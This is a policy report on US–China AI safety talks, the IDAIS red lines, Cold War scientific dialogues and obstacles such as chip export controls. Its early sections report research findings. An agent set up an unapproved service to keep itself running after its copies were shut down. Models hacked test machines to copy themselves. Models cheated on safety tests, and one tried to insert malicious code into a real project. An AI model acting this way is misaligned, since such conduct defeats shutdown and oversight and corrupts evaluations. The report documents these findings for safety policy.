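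Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could replicate themselves from start to finish, and reported that they could in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They repeated the claim in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The models they tested already had access to their own files, so they did not have to get past the security around a company's weights. This helps explain why the Fudan team concluded that the red line had been crossed, while OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own models.

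The Shanghai AI Laboratory was more cautious. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers placed current models in a "yellow zone", a warning band short of the red line. Larger models within a family were more likely to replicate, though size was not the only factor. A later version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes an agent that detected an outside process shutting down copies of its service. It tried to start more copies, and when these kept disappearing, it set up a new service with the same software and settings. The agent already had the tools to do this and did not break into anything, but nobody had approved the new service.

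*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that models broke into vulnerable test machines and installed working copies of a model there in up to 81 percent of attempts. Some models have probably crossed the Beijing line, since it forbids the ability to do this. None of these tests shows that a copy could survive for long on the open internet while people were hunting for it.

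### Has a model crossed the cyberattack line?

For the cyberattack line, a tester would have to measure how much of an attack the model completes on its own, how well defended the target is, and how much damage would follow. UK AISI uses simulated networks in which a model must complete a long chain of steps. It tested Mythos in April 2026, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. A month later, a newer version became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

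Models' cyber abilities have also improved faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

A simulated attack costs nobody money, so testers have to judge whether the same attack would cause "serious financial losses" in the real world. Simulated networks also often lack the staff and alarms that might stop a real intruder. Even so, a model that can take over a whole network by itself could surely cause serious losses at a poorly defended company, and the cyberattack line does not exclude such companies.

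Test scores can also mislead, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that UK AISI checked for cheating tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. In other tests, where the institute allowed internet access and switched off the misuse filters, the most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Such an attempt would count against a model under a limit on behavior as well as under a limit on ability.

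### The three Venice proposals

In Venice, the scientists turned to how governments could enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

The proposal on emergency preparedness would have each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure countries registered their most capable models. The authorities would report incidents, agree on "tripwires" (warning signs that set off a planned response) and prepare for a severe incident.

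Under the proposal on safety assurance, governments would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and governments could forbid further training or release until experts had approved it. Monitoring would continue after release. Engineers make such cases for other dangerous technologies, but nobody yet knows how to calculate a convincing probability that a large language model is safe. The signers wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

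The remaining proposal was for many governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification. At first, this research would let a government check a developer's test results without seeing the developer's secrets. Later, countries might use the same methods to check each other's claims, such as those about large training runs, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into chips.

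The New York Times covered the Venice statement's call for international oversight in an article that Portside's *Sunday Science* reposted. Futurism found the statement vague about the risks. The earlier Beijing statement had described the dangers more clearly, and the Venice signers referred back to it.

### The Singapore Consensus and joint technical work

Scientists have agreed more easily on research priorities than on prohibitions. In May 2025 an international conference published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives, and that participants came from eleven countries, including the United States and China. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing what AI systems can do, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they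 are running. Because it only lists research topics, companies could take part without accepting limits on their models. That may be why the conference attracted three companies whose staff do not appear on the IDAIS lists.

Many of the same people run both projects. Scientists met in Singapore again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee of fourteen. Eight of them, including Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Another member, Chris Meserole, helped launch the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

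Researchers from the two countries have also written together. In May 2024, *Science* published a paper on the risks of advanced AI by Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue and others, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Chinese scientists also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the evidence, which Bengio chairs. China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the state-linked think tank, cited the report in an essay just before the May 2026 summit.

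These are reviews and recommendations. American and Chinese laboratories do not appear to have a public joint program for testing frontier models, but they can still test some of each other's models because many are open-weight. The Shanghai laboratory has tested Meta's Llama models, for example, and Western researchers often test Alibaba's Qwen.

### Who took up the language

Chinese research institutions have done the most with the idea of red lines. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen suggested setting yellow and red lines for AI. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a risk framework based on these lines. It covers self-replication, autonomous AI research, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. This is close to the Beijing list but leaves out power seeking. The laboratory then tested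 eighteen models against the framework. Concordia AI's chief executive and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the IDAIS statement the month the framework came out, so the dialogues plausibly influenced it.

The effect on companies is harder to trace. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Concordia AI cited the Beijing dialogue in a call for international red lines. Sixteen companies there, including Zhipu, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Zhipu's head had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier, but some Western companies already had such policies. In China, twenty-two companies have signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. The 2025 version mentions risks in "frontier fields" but does not define them.

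Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements to write policies and regulations, but he did not name any. The scientists' concerns do appear in some official Chinese texts. China's main standards body for AI has named self-improvement, disobedience and deception as risks, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a government-backed conference in Shanghai, calls for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale", much as the scientists had in Venice. Neither text shows that its drafters got the idea from IDAIS.

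In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organizations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal at the United Nations for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. By early December, no such agreement existed. The incident channel was the closest the United States and China had come to a Venice proposal, but it covers only one item from the emergency plan and includes no model registration or tripwires. It is also weak evidence of the scientists' influence, because hotlines are much older than the dialogues. Shortly before the September summit, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

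### Were the signers already convinced?

One criticism is that the organizers invited people who already agreed. Three of the four founders had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Silicon UK reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" there, but agreement is less remarkable if skeptics did not attend. The signers also cannot commit any government. IDAIS reported that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in March 2024, and a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* treated their presence as tacit endorsement. According to American accounts, the Chinese delegation in Geneva two months later did not show the same enthusiasm.

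The signers' defenders can reply that Americans often doubted whether any senior people in China took these dangers seriously, and that the signatures of Yao, Zhang and Fu Ying show that some do. Concern in China also extends beyond this group. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had not signed any of the first four statements, briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. The signers also needed nobody's clearance, so they could write down five specific limits years before either government was ready to discuss them.

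This reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to persuade the governments. The scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, and Hinton separately met a member of the Politburo and a vice minister in 2025. IDAIS's accounts of its first four meetings mention no similar session with serving American officials, although the American government has more influence over the companies that build the most capable models.

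## What can be learned from US–Soviet scientific dialogues?

American and Soviet scientists met privately for more than thirty years to discuss nuclear weapons, and some of the ideas they exchanged later became government policy. Organizers of AI dialogues often treat those meetings as a model. The Beijing statement on red lines, for example, opens by citing the work of scientists and governments together to avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Scientists seldom gave leaders new aims, though. They sometimes helped leaders who already wanted an agreement by answering a technical objection to it.

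### The main groups

| Group | Began | Who met |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Conferences | 1957 | Scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries |
| Dartmouth Conferences | 1960 | American and Soviet writers, scholars, businesspeople and former officials |
| Soviet–American Disarmament Study (SADS) group | Early 1960s | A small group of scientists and strategists, led on the American side by Paul Doty |
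| Talks between the two academies of sciences | 1981 | Senior scientists, many of whom had advised their governments on weapons |

The Pugwash conferences are named after a village in Nova Scotia where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had a lodge. He offered to pay for the first conference if the scientists held it in the village. Money remained short afterward. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American branch wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years operated on about half that. The early conferences were valuable mostly because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security in 1957, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study.

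The Dartmouth Conferences were less technical. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organized the first at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and later rounds covered trade and regional wars as well as weapons. Doty, a Harvard biochemist, wanted smaller and more private talks than Pugwash's. His committee received Ford Foundation money in 1963 and closed in 1975, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to its papers. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a successor, which Doty helped found, to meet Soviet scientists once or twice a year. It began just as official relations were collapsing over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

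### Seismic monitoring and the 1963 test ban

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from its fallout, but the tremor from a small underground test resembles an earthquake. A ban on all tests therefore depended on seismology. In the summer of 1958, the American, Soviet and allied governments sent experts to Geneva. In under two months, the experts agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 control posts could detect most explosions.

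The consensus soon broke down. New American data suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Opponents of a ban also warned that a country could muffle a test by firing it in a huge cavern, which they claimed could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes this figure as an exaggeration. The US government wanted many inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government saw them as a cover for spying.

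At a private Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed getting around the dispute with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy, offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

But private conversations had also caused a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed the Americans had signaled that a few inspections would be enough. By most accounts, he got this impression from informal exchanges, including one between Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner and a Soviet scientist. When the Americans asked for at least seven inspections, he felt cheated. In the summer of 1963, the two governments gave up on a complete ban and agreed to prohibit tests everywhere except underground, a partial ban that required no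 stations or inspections.

Karnofsky notes that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash with helping to bring about the treaty. The black boxes are good evidence that scientists influenced the Soviet position, but the treaty left out the monitoring they had worked on. Leaders also had strong reasons of their own to stop atmospheric tests after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public anger about fallout. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* gives much of the credit in the West to protest marches.

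### Missile defense and the 1972 treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, some American scientists had come to think these defenses were dangerous, while most Soviet officials thought they were harmless. The scientists thought defenses would speed up the arms race, because if one country's interceptors could stop a hundred warheads, its rival's cheapest response would be to add more than a hundred warheads or decoys. They also thought defenses would make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors would work best against the few missiles left after a surprise attack, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

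The Americans took this argument to a Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply skeptical. By the end of the year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who knew him before and after those meetings credited them for the change. The 2022 case study treats this as strong evidence that the dialogue changed a participant's mind.

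The Soviet government took longer to persuade. In June 1967, President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, saying that defense was moral and attack was not. The United States had already proposed official talks on limiting missiles and was waiting for the Soviets to set a date.

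Doty's group, which included Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, went to Moscow that December. Before it left, members met American officials, and nearly all the specialists on the Soviet Union thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviets into official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). According to the confidential American record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty described how each side planned for the worst and overreacted to the other. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet radio specialist, asked whether ABM systems had really caused the Americans to develop missiles with several warheads. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said they had, and that his country was perhaps overreacting. Wiesner thought one or two hundred missiles on each side would be enough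 to deter an attack.

Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he said was very different from Udaipur. But the group spent its second day on the Vietnam War, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while the war risked a direct confrontation.

Moscow agreed to official talks in June 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969, and they produced the ABM Treaty in May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974. During the talks, Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser and Shchukin sat on the Soviet negotiating team. Besides being an academic, Shchukin was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that ran Soviet arms production, according to the National Security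 Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. He shows that Soviet participants had access to the small circle around Leonid Brezhnev that decided arms control policy, and that the government later gave the same reasons for limiting defenses as the scientists had. But there is almost no record of what the scientists told the leaders, which is the evidence his case most needs. In an interview summarized in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, he said the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. One of his most valuable documents, as he explains in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, is a 1972 report by Millionshchikov that sought to justify continued state support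 for his Pugwash group. Millionshchikov therefore had a strong reason to overstate the group's influence.

Soviet leaders could also have wanted the treaty without the scientists' influence. They heard the same argument from American officials, they wanted an arms agreement of some kind, and their own missile defense system hardly worked. A White House aide wrote in 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm Moscow's defenses, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The Soviets therefore gave up little by limiting the system. Nixon had a similar incentive to accept limits, since in August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system.

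The case study finds it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists made the difference. That seems fair, though perhaps slightly generous to the scientists, given Kosygin's reaction three years after Millionshchikov changed his mind. The treaty also did less than its supporters had hoped. It did not limit missiles with several warheads, which Rathjens had described as the American response to defenses, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast.

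### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

The 1986 experiment addressed the old problem of verifying a test ban. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and suggested that the Soviets might still be conducting small tests. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, thought private scientists could check whether they were. In October he told the American physicist Frank von Hippel his idea for an independent laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had developed a similar plan. It is unclear whether Velikhov or Cochran had heard of the other's plan.

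Cochran presented his version, which would put stations around both the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada, at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July with 20 tons of equipment, by Cochran's account in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies.

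Cochran and his colleagues briefed moderate Democrats in Congress who were not yet convinced. In August the House voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviets did the same, but the Senate did not agree. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's test explosions on site, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. In 1992 Congress forced a halt to American testing and required negotiations on a complete ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

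The link between the scientists and a policy response is easier to see here than in the ABM case, because Congress debates in public and the House voted within weeks. But the main account comes from the participants. Gorbachev had already decided to stop testing and needed someone to show the world that he meant it, so the scientists helped with his policy but did not create it. His interest also had limits, and when Soviet tests resumed in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their stations during them. The Cold War had ended by the time American tests stopped, and its end probably mattered more to the Senate than the seismic monitoring did.

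The scientists disproved a claim that opponents of a test ban had made for a quarter of a century, that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test sites. Von Hippel and his colleagues concluded that visits and demonstrations attract far more attention from governments than papers do, and the House vote supports their conclusion.

### Control, propaganda and wasted years

Soviet participants were not free to speak as individuals. The Communist Party hoped Pugwash would spread Soviet proposals, chose who could attend and watched what they said. A KGB colonel was among the observers in December 1967. Richard Garwin, an American physicist in Doty's group, recalled that the Americans assumed microphones were still recording them when their hosts left the room. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper on letters by the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, quotes his 1982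 complaint that Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". Yet the most influential Soviet members, Millionshchikov and Velikhov, were senior figures in that bureaucracy.

Americans also faced pressure, though it was much milder. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee investigated Pugwash, which critics called a Communist front. For a time, the State Department barred members of one government advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under its auspices.

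Scientists could also mislead their own leaders. In 1987 the director of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away. Velikhov told Gorbachev, who announced it before anyone had checked the calculation. Several experts wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but their letter got lost in the bureaucracy. When Americans and Soviets tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea in 1989, the director's device failed. The best of the other detectors, a neutron detector on a helicopter, worked at up to 70 meters.

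Most meetings had no traceable result. Delegates spent years on plans for complete disarmament, and in 1967 Doty told the Soviets that these plans had been no use for controlling the arms race. The United States did not stop nuclear testing until 29 years after the partial test ban. Regular contact also did not reveal everything, since the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons throughout the academy talks of the 1980s. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call Pugwash's impact on world politics "modest".

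### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

China attended some of the early Pugwash conferences but stayed away from 1960 until the mid-1980s. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (Barrett, 2022) describes the relationship as intermittent even in the first years. In 1988, the US National Academy of Sciences began regular meetings with a group of Chinese nuclear scientists. The group included people who had built China's bomb, so Americans could now discuss deterrence and testing with them.

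The two groups' best-known product is an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms, published in 2008 after two decades of meetings. Unlike the AI glossary teams, the nuclear scientists produced a single list, which suggests that patience helps. It also helped that both sides already understood basic concepts such as "warhead".

From the mid-1990s, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, worked with their Chinese counterparts on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms agreements. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting such material at an institute in Beijing. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox released a public report accusing China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads, and the exchanges ended.

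The accusation concerned a real problem, but some of the evidence for it was weak. American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying, but could not say how much of its progress came from that and how much from published work or its own research. In an assessment published by Stanford University, several scholars found serious errors in the Cox report. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who became the best-known suspect, spent nine months in jail before the government dropped all but one of the fifty-nine charges against him, and the judge apologized for his treatment. None of this restored the program, and the two governments did not open a joint nuclear security center in Beijing until 2016.

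The academy talks survived, probably because they involved no laboratory work. Their effect on Chinese policy is hard to find. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, perhaps more confidently because its scientists had discussed monitoring with foreigners, but it still publishes almost nothing about the size of its arsenal. American and Chinese experts also held a nuclear dialogue for about fifteen years from 2004, which officials attended in a private capacity, but it did not lead to the regular official talks that Washington wanted.

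### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kissinger returned to the subject shortly before his death, in an October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article with the political scientist Graham Allison. They urged Biden and Xi to open talks on AI and drew on the nuclear record, including private discussions among scientists. They also listed differences between the two cases: companies lead the development of AI, its products are hard to count, and it is moving too fast for long negotiations. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, had argued in 2019 that organized groups of experts helped make nuclear arms control possible and could do the same for military AI. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024, were more critical of the comparison because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology.

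Pugwash also cannot show how often dialogues succeed if it was chosen for study because it succeeded, as a doctoral student in arms control history pointed out in a comment on the 2022 case study. The reply was that the case shows how much a dialogue can achieve at best. This is reasonable if a few large successes justify many failures, but a funder choosing between two AI dialogues still would not know whether to expect success or failure.

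Governments owned nuclear weapons, whereas companies own the most capable AI models. The scientists in Moscow in 1967 had helped design such weapons or advised the leaders who controlled them. A professor who persuades a Chinese colleague today that some kind of training is dangerous has probably persuaded someone who doesn't run it. But a company can change its practice without a treaty, so a meeting of the right research directors could have effects that no physicist at Pugwash could have achieved alone.

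The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on visibility. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometers away. A satellite can photograph a data center, but nothing detectable from a distance shows whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or doing routine work. Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Wiesner worried in 1967 that nobody could count mass-produced mobile missiles. In 1986, seismologists could take existing instruments to Kazakhstan, whereas AI scientists would first have to invent the equivalent.

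AI appears to be changing much faster than missile defense did during the US–Soviet dialogues. Eight years passed between the Udaipur conference in 1964 and the ABM Treaty in 1972, and the interceptors were still recognizably the weapons that the scientists had discussed at Udaipur. At the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026, the cyber abilities of AI models would double about twenty times in eight years. A dialogue that meets twice a year could still agree on whom to call or how to investigate an accident, since those agreements go out of date slowly, but an agreed list of dangerous models would be out of date before the next meeting.

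*Civilian use.* Missile interceptors have no civilian use, so the two governments could limit them without hurting an industry. Nuclear power was a closer parallel to AI. At the 1967 meeting, a Soviet delegate described West German fears that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but governments still concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. However, a reactor is a large building with a known purpose, while an AI model that helps a hospital with its records may also be able to find flaws in the hospital's software. Limiting the model's ability to find flaws could easily make it worse at helping with records.

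*What scientists know.* The physicists of the 1960s had an argument that opponents could check with arithmetic, because a decoy costs less than an interceptor. AI researchers can similarly demonstrate some dangers by showing a model breaking into a test network. But they disagree about how likely a future system is to escape human control. A leader who hears confident warnings from some experts and doubts from others may do nothing.

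In 1957, a Soviet physicist had few ways to learn how Americans thought other than meeting them, which made each meeting valuable. Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers within days, and many have studied or worked in the same places, so their meetings do less than Pugwash did to spread technical arguments. The meetings can be more useful for discussing what papers leave out, such as which tests a laboratory would let a foreigner watch.

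## Why have the talks not gone further?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed in writing on a dialogue, an incident channel and a sentence about nuclear weapons. None of these limits what either country may build. The main reason is competition, since each government suspects that a limit on AI would help the other more. The change of administration in Washington in 2025 also set the talks back by ending the only official channel on AI. Negotiators have not yet faced some other obstacles, such as the difficulty of checking how a rival trained its models, because they have never tried to agree on limits.

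### Competition over chips and models

Training and running a capable model takes enormous computing power, so a country with fewer advanced chips should have weaker models or develop capable ones later. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022 to keep its lead. This affects how Chinese officials interpret American safety proposals. If American officials suggest that both countries delay models until they pass certain tests, the delay might prevent an accident, but it might also preserve the American lead. Chinese officials cannot easily tell which purpose the Americans care about, and many Americans care about both.

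Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development in a September 2026 essay. He wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions, but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", ABC News reported. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted the government talks to put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American abilities, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Chinese negotiators who read such proposals had reason to think the limits would fall mainly on China.

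The newest chip restriction took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license for chips it knows will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them, a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands used to train leading models. Linked data centers count together, and those already above the limit have ninety days to get a license. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that suppliers also need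 a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials will discuss shared risks with a department that has just cut their companies' access to chips. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

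The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 it began judging license applications for chips like the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. If he is right, offering second-tier chips would win less cooperation on AI than supporters of such a bargain might hope.

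American officials also accuse China of copying models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House memo in April accused Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Chinese embassy called the charge "baseless". In September the US government accused six companies of distillation and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

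These charges make technical exchanges harder. A good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack contains difficult problems and correct answers, which are also useful for training models. American officials who believe China is already taking such answers will hesitate to hand over more. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July, it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

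MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips, open-weight models and access to American models out of the AI talks, and would not use the talks to hold China back. McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that those controls can be kept separate from the talks. China accepted roughly this arrangement in September 2026, when it agreed to the dialogue without getting a promise on chips. The arrangement would be harder to maintain if the talks moved from exchanging information to limiting models, because a limit can change which country leads even if the talks don't cover chips.

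### Suspended dialogues

China treats dialogue as part of the whole relationship and sometimes suspends it over an unrelated dispute. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and illegal drugs. The two countries did not agree to restore the military talks until the Woodside summit fifteen months later. They held one round of talks on nuclear arms in Washington in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended discussion of another because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

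American officials usually argue that rivals most need to talk about dangerous subjects when relations are bad. Chinese officials believe that talks reassure the Americans, and that refusing to hold them is therefore an easy way to protest without using force. They may also worry that safer relations would make the United States bolder over Taiwan, much as some of them worry that hotlines encourage American patrols.

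Neither government follows its own approach consistently. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after suspending the nuclear talks, and Xi met Trump three days after Washington announced the new chip rule. These few cases suggest that Beijing is more willing to cancel meetings between officials than a summit that Xi wants.

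After the Geneva talks, RSIS argued that a dialogue on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. The governments could still limit how much other disputes disrupt it. Canceling a scheduled round with an announced delegation is a visible way to protest, whereas few people would notice if China canceled a weekly test message between two duty offices. Routine low-level contact is therefore more likely to survive a crisis over Taiwan than a dialogue led by a vice premier, though lower-level officials can decide much less.

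### Who can test a model and who can decide

Even if both presidents want an agreement, the people who understand the models may lack the power to carry it out, and the officials who have that power may be unable to evaluate the models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The table draws on its account of the main agencies.

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
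| **United States** | | |
| CAISI | The government's largest group of frontier model testers | Power to require a test or block a release |
| Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 | A general role in governing AI |
| National Security Agency | Expertise in AI, cyberattack and cyberdefense | Suitability for early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
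| National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Coordination of cyber policy and protection of networks | Responsibility for biological risks or how models behave |
| State Department | Experience of arms control and crises | Authority over the commercial side of AI |
| Treasury | Access to the president and leadership of the talks | A large staff and a history of work on AI |
| **China** | | |
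| Cyberspace Administration | Power to clear AI services for public use | Specialization in frontier risks |
| Industry ministry and planning commission | Control of standards, industrial policy and computing infrastructure | Specialization in frontier risks |
| Foreign Ministry | Conduct of international talks | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Public security and state security ministries | Cyber and intelligence expertise | A visible part in the talks |
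| Armed forces | Knowledge of military risks | A place in the civilian chain of command |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Model testing | Official authority |

Suppose the two governments wanted to test every new frontier model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could explain its test but not promise that American companies would submit their models to it. Treasury officials might get that promise from the White House, but they could not judge whether the Chinese test was as strict. The Shanghai laboratory could run a test that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had agreed to, but the Cyberspace Administration would have to make companies submit their models. Each answer would require more consultation at home, and any of these agencies could delay it.

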